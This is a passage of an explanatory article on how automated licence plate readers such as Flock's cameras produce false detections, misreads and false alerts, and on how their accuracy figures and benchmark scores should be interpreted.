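# Failure modes of computer vision in deployed surveillance and licence plate recognition

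## How a plate-reading camera works and where errors enter

A plate reader is a camera system that finds licence plates in images and turns them into text. Americans mostly call it an automated license plate reader (ALPR), and the British usually call it automatic number plate recognition (ANPR). Its software uses computer vision, the field of computing that extracts information from images. The system may mistake a bumper sticker for a plate or misread a real plate. Even when it reads a plate correctly, police may go after the wrong car because the list of wanted vehicles is out of date.

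Britain's Police Scientific Development Branch invented plate recognition in 1976, and police first used it to make an arrest, over a stolen car, in 1981. Cheaper software spread it in the 1990s. Police now use plate readers to spot wanted vehicles as they pass and to look up afterwards where a vehicle has been. *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists intelligence gathering, the search for suspects and crime scene analysis among the police uses. Toll operators use the cameras too, as do garages, shopping centres and car parks, according to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. A system that a council approved for one of these purposes can end up being used for another, which is known as function creep.

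An exact count of plate-reading cameras in the United States is hard to find. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* put the national total above 100,000 in June 2026 and attributed the vast majority to one company, Flock Safety. But ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Flock does not disclose how many cameras it has installed, so outsiders cannot check that share against company figures. Flock started in 2017 and sold first to homeowners' associations. ASIS International reports that about 7,000 of the more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies now lease its cameras, and Fortune (2026) found them in 49 states.

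Large police forces were using plate readers from other makers before Flock grew to this size. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites a 2020 federal survey in which nearly 90% of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more sworn deputies reported using them. But much of the recent evidence on failures concerns Flock's equipment, and it may not apply to a British motorway camera or a car-park barrier.

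British figures are firmer, though they count different things. The Home Office's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, reports that law enforcement agencies have access to data from 12,076 camera locations in England, Scotland and Wales. One location can have several cameras. *National ANPR Service (NAS) and National ANPR Strategic Platform (NASP)* (2025), a data protection assessment, puts the number of cameras at over 18,000 and their output at more than 90 million reads a day, or about 5,000 per camera. A read is the text result from one passing vehicle, whether or not it is correct. These figures exclude council and car park cameras because, according to the 2025 assessment, the national system takes reads only from law enforcement agencies.

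### One car, from trigger to alert

Suppose a car passes a plate reader on a roadside pole at night. A motion trigger starts the camera, which saves power and avoids recording hours of empty road. Because the trigger detects only motion, a cyclist or a swaying branch can also set it off, and the later stages must then process pictures that contain no plate.

The camera takes a burst of images, each with an exposure short enough to limit motion blur. A car at 100 km/h moves nearly 3 cm in 1/1000 of a second and about 11 cm in 1/250 of a second, while the strokes of a plate character are about 1 cm wide. Much of this movement is along the camera's line of sight, which causes less blur. Most dedicated plate cameras light the scene with infrared, and many countries issue retroreflective plates, which send light back towards its source. The plate then appears as a bright rectangle with dark characters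 on a dim car. Reflective stickers and road signs also stand out.

*Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) used data that hackers copied from one Flock camera to report that the device could produce a burst of dozens of images of a single vehicle. Several weeks of its logs recorded more than a million images.

A model called the detector then draws boxes around objects in the image and gives each a class, such as plate, vehicle or person. The software cuts out the box labelled "plate", and a second model turns this crop into characters. The system then identifies which state or country issued the plate. It compares the result with a hot list, a list of wanted plates, and sends police an alert if they match. In the United States the alert goes to officers in the area, one of whom should look at the picture before anyone stops the car.

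These stages can run in different places. The Flock camera that Cox examined detected vehicles, plates, people and bicycles on the device itself. Cox wrote that the company's servers "presumably" read the plate, but the recovered files did not show where this happened. According to Flock Safety's data sheet for its Falcon camera, the cloud platform holds the searchable vehicle data and sends the hot-list alerts. Other makers' systems can run every stage at the roadside, which is useful in a patrol car because officers want the result while the other vehicle is still in sight.

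The division of work between camera and server affects which errors can be fixed later. A server can run a better recognition model over stored images, but if a car never set off the trigger, there is no image to process. The division also affects what data the camera holds. A ZDNET article reposted by beSpacific says that Flock's records do not stay inside the roadside camera, yet the storage that the hackers copied contained video of thousands of vehicle detections. Both can be true if the finished text record exists only in the cloud and footage remains on the device.

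### How the detector decides that something is a plate

Detection combines two older tasks, classification and localisation, and applies them to many objects in one image. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of vision methods for road scenes, describe classification as identifying what an image shows and localisation as finding where the object is. A localisation network outputs a box, typically as the coordinates of its top-left corner, its width and its height. A classification network learns simple edges and textures in its early layers, and parts and whole objects in later ones.

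In a common design, the software proposes many candidate boxes across the image, most of which contain nothing of interest. For each box, the network computes one raw number per class, and a formula converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. One such formula, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the scores add up to 1. The highest score becomes the box's confidence score, and the software discards boxes whose confidence score falls below a set threshold.

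Consider a white bumper sticker with a dark border and block capitals. The scores here are invented, but the arithmetic is the real one. The detector has classes for plate, vehicle, person, bicycle and background, and for the sticker it computes raw numbers of 2.2 for plate, 1.4 for background, −0.5 for vehicle and −2 each for person and bicycle. Softmax then gives

score(plate) = e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^1.4 + e^−0.5 + e^−2 + e^−2) ≈ 0.65.

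Background gets 0.29. Because the sticker's plate score of 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.5, the result is a false plate detection, meaning a box labelled "plate" around something that is not a plate. This happens without any malfunction in the ordinary sense, because the detector has no class for "sticker", the object shares most of the features that separate plates from bodywork, and the score measures resemblance to training examples. A score of 0.65 means that 65% of such boxes contain plates only if someone has tested the detector and found that its scores behave that way. On the camera that Cox described, the software even picked out an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag.

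Several candidate boxes usually land on the same object, so the software has to remove duplicates. It measures how far two boxes coincide by their intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

If two boxes of 100 by 50 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression, the usual procedure for removing duplicate detections, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit such as 0.5. It then repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Testers also use IoU, counting a detection as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box is high enough.

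Duplicate removal keeps both boxes when a sticker is half a metre from the plate, because their IoU is zero. A designer could add a rule allowing one plate per vehicle, which would keep the real plate at 0.97 and drop the sticker at 0.65. The rule fails when the real plate is dirty, hidden or out of view, because the sticker is then the best candidate left. It also needs exceptions for a car with a trailer, or with a bicycle rack that carries its own plate.

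Raising the detector's score threshold is the obvious way to reject more objects that aren't plates, but it can also reject real plates. Suppose a detector scores four real plates at 0.97 (clean), 0.88 (slightly angled), 0.71 (in shadow) and 0.58 (muddy). It also scores a sticker at 0.65, a telephone number on a van door at 0.46 and a radiator grille at 0.21. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are plates, and recall is the share of real plates that the detector accepts.

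| Threshold | Real plates accepted | Real plates missed | False plate detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 25% |

*Invented scores, for illustration.*

Any threshold high enough to reject the sticker also rejects the muddy plate. Better training can separate the two groups of scores further, but wherever they overlap the designer has to choose between false positives and misses. Huang and colleagues note that precision matters most where false positives do more harm than misses, and recall in the opposite case. There is a case for a low threshold in police use, because a missed plate may belong to a stolen car and leaves no record that anyone could later complain about, whereas a sticker's text will rarely match a hot list. However, a low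 threshold also fills the database with cropped images of stickers and slogans, which may be searchable.

### From the crop to the characters

Recognition starts with an image cropped to the plate. If the crop is slightly too narrow, it cuts off the first or last character, and later models can't read the missing character. The software then straightens the image and evens out its brightness. Older programs split the image into single characters and classify each one. When splitting, they may treat a bolt head as part of a character, or two touching characters as one. Newer programs often pass the whole image to a network that outputs a string.

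A misread occurs when the system reports the wrong text for a real plate by substituting, dropping or adding characters. Most substitutions are between characters with similar shapes. If a plate is 100 pixels wide and carries seven characters, each gets about 14 pixels including the gap beside it, and the details that distinguish similar characters shrink to a pixel or two. The digit 0 and the letter O differ at most in width and curvature, and on some plates they are identical. A 2 looks much like a 7 when a plate frame hides its base, and blur can turn the diagonals of an M into a bar, making it look like an H. How often each pair is confused depends on the typeface, the camera and the model, so the rate on one system is a poor guide to the rate on another.

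Engadget reported that police in Colorado have pulled over several drivers after Flock cameras confused the digit 0 with the letter O. Typeface design can help with some pairs of characters. When the Netherlands changed its plates in 2002, the new lettering had small gaps in characters such as P and R to make them easier for machines to distinguish.

Character size and layout cause another kind of misread. Some American plates stack two small letters or set small digits between large ones. Software designed for a single row of equal-height characters may treat the small ones as decoration. For example, a Flock system registered a New Jersey plate as 34 DTM, without its small middle digits, according to an article reposted in SoylentNews' *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*.

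Many readers also use knowledge of what plates look like as text. Current British plates have two letters, two digits and three letters, so a round character in third position must be a zero. This is a language prior, an expectation about which strings are likely before the software looks at the image. Designers can write it as explicit rules, or a network can absorb it from training on thousands of real plates. In probability terms,

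P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text),

where the first factor on the right measures how well the text fits the picture and the second is the prior.

The prior corrects errors on real plates, but it can also make software misread a sticker as a valid plate number. For example, a state's plates might have three letters followed by four digits, and a sticker might read BIG BOSS. The sticker also has seven characters, and its last four resemble digits, since B looks like 8, O like 0 and S like 5. If the image of the fourth character fits B better than 8, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the prior gives a letter in that position only a 1% chance, the products are 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for B and 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297 for 8. After scaling, the software is about 98% sure of an 8. It reads the remaining characters as 055 in the same way and outputs BIG8055, which may be somebody's plate number. Software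 without the prior would have returned BIGBOSS, which a simple format check could have rejected. In places that sell personalised plates, however, BIGBOSS might be genuine, and the check would reject it wrongly.

The other common repair is to combine several images from the burst. If each of five images gives the right character with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time instead of 10%. But the errors may not be independent. Headlight glare may affect only one image, while a sticker or a zero that looks like an O appears in all five. The vote then returns the same wrong character, and the agreement between images makes it look more reliable.

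### The issuing state, the hot list and the officer

Two cars from different American states can carry the same characters, so the text alone does not identify a vehicle. The system has to infer the state from the plate's design, including its colours, slogan and printed state name. A dealer's frame often covers the name, and an infrared image contains no ordinary colour. A jurisdiction error occurs when the system reads the characters correctly but gets the issuing state or country wrong. This affects searches as well as alerts, since Flock Safety's brochure lists state of registration as a search filter.

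The result of comparing a plate with the hot list depends on what counts as a match. An operator may require identical text. A system that opens a gate for known cars may tolerate one wrong character, since a stranger with an almost identical plate is unlikely to turn up. The same tolerance would be much riskier on a public road. With 36 possible symbols and seven positions, each entry would match 7 × 35 = 245 other strings. Partial entries also increase the number of possible matches, as an entry that leaves out two digits fits a hundred different plates. Flock has defended alerts on partial matches, saying that police asked for them because witnesses often remember only part of a plate. Its representative, whose remarks SoylentNews reposted, said that the company tries to train officers to compare the full plate with the entry.

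The hot list itself can be wrong. A clerk mistypes a plate, or police return a stolen car to its owner and nobody deletes the entry. A hot-list error is a false alert from such an entry, and even a perfect camera would produce it. British police rules treat the upkeep of these lists as a separate task. The version history of *NASPLE v3.5* (2026), the national standard for police plate readers, records an October 2024 revision to the section on the accuracy and deletion of "vehicle of interest" lists, as hot lists are called in Britain.

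An officer makes the last check. The College of Policing tells investigators that identifying a vehicle by its plate should not replace other enquiries or an officer's discretion. An officer who looks at the photograph will spot a sticker at once and most misreads within seconds. Where 0 and O look alike to people too, the officer has to compare the car with the registration record. Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026) explains that the company's cameras also capture a vehicle's make, model and colour, so software could do some of this checking, for example by flagging a red pickup matched to a grey saloon on the list. None of these comparisons will catch an outdated entry, because the plate, car and list all agree. Officers can discover that mistake only by calling the agency that made the entry.

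For this reason, two measures of quality can differ widely. Read accuracy is the share of plates that a system reads fully correctly, and it means little unless one knows whether the tester counted all the plates that passed or only those the detector found. Alert precision is the share of alerts that concern a vehicle that is actually wanted. The errors below affect the two measures differently. They can occur in any maker's plate reader, but how often depends on the installation and the list of wanted vehicles it uses.

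| Error | What goes wrong | Where it arises | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False plate detection | The detector labels a sticker, sign or patch as a plate | Detection | A higher threshold, at the cost of missed plates; a format check; a look at the crop |
| Misread | Recognition changes, drops or adds a character on a real plate | Cropping or character recognition | A vote over several images, if the errors are independent; a look at the photograph; the registration record |
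| Jurisdiction error | The characters are right, but the system assigns the wrong state or country | Identification of the issuing state | A look at the plate's design; a registration check in the right state |
| Partial match | The software accepts an entry that fits only part of the plate | Hot-list comparison, often after an incomplete entry or a dropped character | A rule that demands identical text; an officer who compares the full plate with the entry |
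| Hot-list error | The entry is wrong or outdated, though the camera read the plate correctly | Creation or upkeep of the list | Prompt deletion of old entries; a call to the agency that made the entry |

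## What an accuracy figure means when millions of plates are read

Police forces, manufacturers and journalists describe a plate reader's performance with at least five different rates, and they often quote one as if it were another. The rates have different denominators, so the same cameras can score 98% on one and 30% on another.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Capture rate | plates that produce a read ÷ plates that pass |
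| Character accuracy | characters read correctly ÷ characters on the plates read |
| Read accuracy | plates read with every character right ÷ plates read |
| Alert precision | alerts about a vehicle that is in fact wanted ÷ all alerts |
| Wrongful stops per read | stops of innocent drivers after a false alert ÷ all reads |

Some testers divide the number of plates read completely correctly by the number that passed, including those the camera missed. The result equals the capture rate multiplied by the read accuracy. If 1,000 plates pass and the system produces reads for 980 of them, 931 of which are completely correct, its capture rate is 98% and its read accuracy is 95%, but it has correctly read only 93% of the plates that passed.

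Testers can't calculate a capture rate from the system's own records, because those records don't include the cars it missed. They need an independent count, for example from a person watching video. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* lists capture rate and accuracy among the things a buyer should measure, at different speeds and on different types of plate. Flock Safety's *State DOT Validation Shows Reliable Traffic Data at Scale* reports that the company compared its cameras' traffic counts with other counts in seven states, covering more than 2.3 million vehicles. The comparison is not evidence of how well the cameras read plates, because a camera can count a car without reading its plate.

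Most of these rates do not properly account for false plate detections. A system can read a bumper sticker as a plate, but a tester who starts from a list of real plates will never count that error because there is no real plate to compare the read with.

### From characters to whole plates

If a system reads each character correctly with probability *r*, and the errors are independent, then it gets all *L* characters of a plate right with probability

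read accuracy = r^L.

With 99% character accuracy and seven characters, this is 0.99^7 ≈ 0.932. One wrong character in 100 becomes about one wrong plate in 15.

In practice the errors are not independent. Mud, glare or blur tends to affect several characters at once, and a plate containing a zero or an O is more likely to be misread than one without. If a system misreads 7 of the 700 characters on 100 seven-character plates, it reads 93 plates correctly when each error falls on a different plate and 99 when all seven fall on the same one. Character accuracy of 99% can therefore mean a read accuracy anywhere from 93% to 99%, and the independence formula gives nearly the worst case.

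Flock publishes an "OCR accuracy" figure of more than 96%. (OCR is optical character recognition, the conversion of an image into text.) Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by a crisis communications firm, treats the 96% as a rate per character and calculates that about 75% of seven-character plates would be read correctly (0.96^7 ≈ 0.75). This assumes that character errors are independent. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 72% to 96%. The post then multiplies by Flock's figures for capture (98%) and for identifying the issuing state (97%), and concludes that about 71% of reads are fully correct. But missed plates produce no reads, so the capture rate should not be included. Without it the result is 73%, still assuming independence.

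### Flock's 93% and 99%

Flock has claimed accuracy of 93% to 99% at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) gives the lower figure as a claim that the cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass them. The institute represents residents who are suing two cities over plate readers. Red Banyan traces the 93% figure to a statement Flock made in litigation, but does not name the case. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, reports the higher figure as a claim that the system is 99% accurate, which is less clear because it could refer to characters, plates or alerts.

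Neither number comes with a test that an outsider could repeat. Red Banyan notes that Flock has published no method or sample size for its accuracy figures and describes the test conditions only as "optimal deployment conditions".

The volume figure also comes from Flock, whose *National LPR Network* advertises more than 20 billion plate reads a month. Jalopnik's *Here's The Unimaginably Huge Number Of Pictures Taken By Flock Cameras* quotes a company post from February 2026 that calls them "vehicle reads", while FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* describes them as 20 billion vehicles passing the cameras. Reads and passing vehicles are different quantities, because a vehicle that the camera misses produces no read. Several writers have nevertheless multiplied the 20 billion by whichever error rate they had.

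| Accuracy used | Errors per month | What the writer took them to be |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1.4 billion | Times that police may receive no information or bad information (FOX 9) |
| 93% | Well over 1 billion | Inaccurate readings (Institute for Justice) |
| 96% | 800 million | Potential wrongful tickets, arrests and police encounters (Jalopnik) |
| 99% | 200 million | Mistakes (Hughes) |
| 29% | 14.2 billion | Potential stops over a technical error (Jalopnik) |

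The last row contains the clearest mistake. Jalopnik took the 29% alert precision that police in Roseville, California, measured on their own Flock cameras and applied it, as an illustration, to every read in the country. Almost all reads match nothing on a hot list, so they never reach an officer as an alert.

The 1.4 billion needs more care. If 93% is the share of passing plates that the cameras capture accurately, the other 7% consists of misreads and misses together. With a capture rate of *c*, the read accuracy is 0.93/*c*, and 20 billion reads contain

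wrong reads = 20 billion × (1 − 0.93/c).

| Capture rate | Wrong reads per month | Plates missed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 billion | 0 |
| 98% | 1.02 billion | 0.41 billion |
| 95% | 0.42 billion | 1.05 billion |
| 93% | 0 | 1.51 billion |

*Calculated from Flock's 93% and 20 billion, for four possible capture rates.*

The 93% claim alone does not establish a billion wrong reads. But if Flock's separate claim of more than 98% capture holds for the same cameras, there are between 1.0 and 1.4 billion wrong reads, and the Institute for Justice is roughly right. FOX 9 allowed for missing reads with the words "no information", though most of the bad information stays in a database unless somebody searches for it.

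The number of wrong reads can also exceed the number of plates misread, because cameras read the same plate many times. The United States has about 300 million registered vehicles, so 20 billion reads a month is an average of nearly 70 per vehicle, and a single car with a bent or muddy plate can account for dozens of errors.

Flock's 93% and 96% figures can both be true, though Red Banyan thinks they appear to conflict. If 96% is the share of captured plates read entirely correctly, multiplying it by the 98% capture rate gives 94%, close to the 93% claim. If 96% is the share of characters read correctly, the two figures are consistent only if errors are heavily concentrated on a few plates. The 99% figure could also be a character rate, since the chance of reading a seven-character plate correctly would then be 0.99^7, or 93%, if errors are independent. Or it could describe newer cameras.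 Only Flock can settle this, by publishing what it counted.

Flock and its critics can also disagree about whether an error occurred. In the New Jersey case from the previous section, the plate carried two small digits that were missing from the text 34 DTM. Police told FOX 9 that the theft report had also gone into the national database with incomplete numbers. In remarks included in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Flock's representative maintained that the software had read the plate correctly. Under the definition of read accuracy used here, a result that omits two characters from the plate is a misread, whatever the list contains.

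Flock's website also claims that only nine of every million vehicle alerts are flagged as inaccurate, according to *Clocking Flock*, an article in ASIS International's magazine *Security Management*, which could not verify the claim. If every wrong alert were flagged, alert precision would be 99.999%. But an officer who sees that the plate is wrong and drives on may not report the error. The police analysis in Roseville found that 71% of alerts were wrong. One city's cameras cannot give a national rate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the nine per million mostly measures how rarely officers report errors.

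### Why rare wanted cars make false alerts common

Most cars that pass a plate reader are not wanted by anyone, so even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. The arithmetic is the same for every maker. Let *N* be the number of reads, *a* the read accuracy, *h* the chance that a misread matches an entry on the hot list, and *W* the number of wanted cars that pass. Then, as long as *W* is tiny compared with *N*,

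false alerts = N × (1 − a) × h

true alerts = W × a

alert precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts).

In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000,000 reads at 95% accuracy, and each misread has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the list of wanted plates. It produces 50,000 misreads, 50 of which become false alerts. If 100 wanted cars pass, the system reads 95 of them correctly, and its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 95/145, or about 66%. If only 20 pass, it reads 19 correctly, and precision falls to 19/69, or about 28%. The same cameras and software can therefore give less reliable alerts in a quiet suburb than in a city with many stolen cars.

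| Invented case, 1,000,000 reads | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wanted cars pass | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 20 wanted cars pass | 19 | 50 | 28% |
| 100 wanted cars; read accuracy of 99% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 wanted cars; hot list twice as long | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 200 wanted cars; hot list twice as long | 190 | 100 | 66% |
| 100 wanted cars; one local car misread as a listed plate 22 times | 95 | 72 | 57% |
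| 100 wanted cars; 40 others pass with outdated entries | 95 | 88 | 52% |

Doubling the hot list doubles the chance that a misread matches an entry. Whether that lowers precision depends on where the added cars are. If police add local stolen cars, true alerts rise too and precision stays at 66%. If they add entries from distant states whose cars rarely come by, false alerts rise with almost no additional true alerts, so precision falls.

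If a state's plates have three letters and four digits, there are 26^3 × 10^4, or about 176 million, possible plates. If misreads were spread evenly over all of them, the list would need about 176,000 entries for each misread to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a match.

Confusion between similar characters, such as 8 and B or 2 and 7, concentrates false alerts on a few owners. Red Banyan argues that it makes a match far more likely than chance. That is true in comparison with random strings, most of which are not valid plates, but if the listed plates are a fair sample of those in use, the confusion barely changes the average rate of false matches. Suppose a commuter's plate has an 8 where a stolen plate has a 9, and the two are otherwise identical. If the commuter passes the same camera 44 times in a month and the software makes the mistake half the time, that car adds 22 false alerts. An analyst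 who counted misidentified cars instead of alerts would add only one.

Outdated entries limit precision, however accurately the cameras read plates. In the last row of the table, a perfect reader would still send 40 false alerts alongside 100 true ones, a precision of 71%. In Los Angeles, police counted 161 false stolen-vehicle alerts and 337 that led to recoveries, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* Red Banyan attributes the false alerts to the databases.

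Red Banyan explains the 71% in Roseville with a similar invented case, in which one passing vehicle in 1,000 is wanted and one read in 400 of the remaining vehicles falsely matches the list. A million reads then produce about 1,000 true alerts and 2,500 false ones. This effect is real, but the inputs seem high. The same post cites a Maryland finding that about 0.2% of reads, or 2,000 per million, produced a hit of any kind, and most of those hits concerned registration or emissions. The invented case has 3,500 alerts per million for wanted cars alone. It shows that rare wanted cars could lead to a rate like Roseville's, but doesn't establish that they caused it there.

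The result also depends on what counts as an alert. A police force that lists lapsed registrations as well as stolen cars will get many more alerts than one that lists only stolen cars, and its precision will be higher if the registration records are up to date. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) defines an alert to include matches on a vehicle's characteristics, so some alerts involve no plate text.

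The number of wrongful stops also depends on what officers do after an alert. If they stop one in ten of the cars flagged by the 50 false alerts, there are 5 wrongful stops per million reads. If they check every plate first and act only on a match, misreads should cause almost none. The national rate is unknown. The Institute for Justice found at least 27 cases since 2018 in press reports and court records, and considers that an undercount because no comprehensive database of such errors exists.

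### Matching many attributes at once

An ordinary hot-list alert depends on one string of characters. A surveillance system could instead collect many facts about each person, such as places visited and purchases made, and flag anyone who matches enough items on a list of suspicious ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows mathematically how such a system can still produce false alerts, even though requiring many matches seems a strong protection against them. The result applies to a general model of screening and uses no data from Flock or any plate reader.

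The model has *k* yes-or-no attributes, and an innocent person matches each with a small probability *p*, so an innocent person has λ = *kp* matches by chance on average. The system flags anyone with at least *m* matches. Pollanen's example has 1,000 attributes, each with a 0.5% chance of a match, so λ is 5. The threshold *m* is 15.

The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is 0.005^15, or about 3 × 10^−35. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose them. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 0.02. The chance that the other 985 attributes all fail to match is about 0.007, so the chance of exactly 15 matches is roughly 1.5 in 10,000. The chance of 15 or more is just over 2 in 10,000.

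Pollanen uses the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, under which the chance that the system flags an innocent person is

q = P(X ≥ m) ≈ 1 − Σ e^−λ λ^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to m − 1.

For λ = 5 and *m* = 15, *q* is 0.000226. Among a million innocent people the system would flag about 226, and the chance that it flags nobody is around 10^−98. (The exact sum gives about 216 people instead of 226.)

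The paper's main theorem estimates how large a population can get before false alerts become likely. Write the threshold as *c* times the expected number of chance matches, so that *c* is 3 here. The critical population then grows roughly as

n_crit ∝ √λ × e^(λD), where D = c ln c − c + 1.

In the example, D is about 1.3 and the formula gives about 1,500 people, though it holds only up to a constant factor. One false alert is expected in a population of 1/*q*, or about 4,400. Because the critical size depends exponentially on λD, a modest change in the threshold or the amount of data changes it greatly.

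When the amount of data is fixed, raising the threshold can sharply reduce false alerts. In the example, raising it from 15 to 20 cuts the expected number from 226 to about 0.35. Pollanen's conclusion that no threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale is therefore too strong for fixed data. The higher threshold does make the system miss real targets with fewer than 20 matches, but the model leaves this out because it treats everyone as innocent. Pollanen's argument is stronger when the data keep growing. If the system monitors 2,000 attributes instead of 1,000, the average innocent person has 10 chance matches, and a threshold of 20 flags about 3,450 people in a million. A threshold of 15 would flag about 83,000.

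Unequal exposure to cameras has a similarly steep effect. If members of one group average 7.5 chance matches instead of 5 because they live where cameras are denser, they are about 45 times as likely to reach the threshold of 15. Pollanen calls this structural bias because it arises even when the same rule applies to everyone.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The simplest version gives every attribute the same match probability, although the approximation still holds if the probabilities differ, as long as they are all small. It also treats a person's attributes as independent, but places are not independent, because somebody who drives past one flagged address often drives past its neighbours. Pollanen accounts for this dependence by replacing *k* with a smaller effective number of attributes.

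The model assumes independence between people as well. The paper draws the doubtful conclusion that events affecting many people together, such as a large gathering, would only make a false alert more likely. This is correct if the gathering raises each person's own chance of matching. If those chances stay the same, the expected number of false alerts remains 226, but the alerts cluster, so the chance of having none rises. In the extreme case where the system flags either everybody or nobody, the chance of any false alert would be 0.0226% instead of nearly 100%.

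None of this gives an error rate for reading plates. The theorem becomes relevant if police combine plate reads with other records, or search months of movements for anyone who was near several crime scenes, because then they are looking for coincidences among many attributes.

### How many false positives travellers say they would accept

Whether 226 false alerts in a million is too many is a value judgement. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the public would accept in a related field, airline passenger screening. European Union law requires states to check passenger name records, which include identity and payment details from bookings, against police databases and risk criteria. Targets are rare here too, and at an assumed accuracy of 99.9% the system would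 wrongly flag an expected 500,000 people a year.

The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland. They combined vignettes (short descriptions of a situation for respondents to judge) with a method for estimating the highest false positive rate that people consider justified for safety. The estimated limit was 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, a statistically significant difference, although the consequences for a wrongly flagged passenger were the same. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, since people already expect heavy checks at airports. The difference also suggests that consent to surveillance in one setting does not carry over when authorities extend it to another.

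Both limits are surprisingly high. The estimate of 500,000 false positives at a rate of 0.1% implies about 500 million screened passengers a year, and 14.7% of them would be more than 70 million people. Few respondents probably had such a total in mind. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' unusual trust in their authorities raised the figures, and they question how well people account for privacy harms to others. The respondents were also judging checks on travellers. An American driver facing officers with drawn guns suffers a different harm, so the 14.7% limit is not evidence of what the public would tolerate from plate readers.

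EU law relies on a person to review every automated match before other authorities act on it, much as American police departments rely on an officer to compare the plate with the alert. Wernick and colleagues object that the EU's highest court treated this review as a safeguard without considering the number of false positives. At 500,000 false positives a year, reviewers would have to clear nearly 1,400 innocent passengers every day.

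## Laboratory benchmarks and independent product tests

Researchers test plate recognition on public image collections, so anyone can repeat the tests. Rayson Laroca, a Brazilian computer scientist, and his colleagues have published several studies of how well models perform on these collections and how far the scores apply elsewhere. They tested research models and two commercial products but none of Flock's cameras, so their results concern the technology in general.

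### How researchers score a plate reader

A test begins with a labelled dataset, a collection of images with the right answers attached. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization in License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called RodoSol-ALPR, with 20,000 images from toll booths on a Brazilian highway. Half of them show motorcycles. Each image is labelled with the plate's text and the position of its four corners. The researchers divided the dataset into 8,000 training images to teach a model, 4,000 validation images to choose its settings, and 8,000 test images to score it.

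For detection, the 2022 study counted a box as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box (IoU) was above 0.5. Later work by the same group used 0.7, because a box that passes the stricter limit usually contains all the characters.

The measure for recognition is the "recognition rate", the share of all test plates read with every character right. Plates that the detector misses count as errors, so the rate is close to capture rate multiplied by read accuracy. However, it leaves out cars that were never photographed, because they aren't in the dataset.

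Jurisdiction errors don't affect the score. A plate from mainland China begins with a Chinese character for the province, but these tests count all such characters as one symbol, so a model isn't penalised for misreading the province. For American plates, the models only have to return the characters, not the state.

### The best recent scores

*Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion* (Laroca, Estevam and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 recognition models on 12 public datasets. To the researchers' knowledge, it is the most extensive test in the field. They trained the models on eight of the datasets, and two models tied for the highest average on the test images from those eight, at 97.9%. One of them, TRBA, also had the highest average on the four datasets not used in training, at 92.9%. TRBA was designed to read any text in street scenes,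 and the researchers retrained it on plates. The table compares TRBA with OpenALPR, a commercial product.

| Dataset | Origin of plates | Test plates | TRBA | OpenALPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Cars | California | 46 | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| UCSD-Stills | California | 60 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| EnglishLP | Europe | 102 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| ChineseLP | Mainland China | 161 | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| AOLP | Taiwan | 687 | 98.8% | 97.1% |
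| SSIG-SegPlate | Brazil | 804 | 99.3% | 93.0% |
| UFPR-ALPR | Brazil | 1,800 | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| RodoSol-ALPR | Brazil, old and new designs | 8,000 | 97.3% | 69.3% |
| OpenALPR-EU (unseen) | Europe | 108 | 99.1% | – |
| PKU (unseen) | Mainland China | 2,253 | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| CLPD (unseen) | Mainland China | 1,200 | 96.2% | 91.8% |
| CD-HARD (unseen) | Various | 104 | 76.9% | – |

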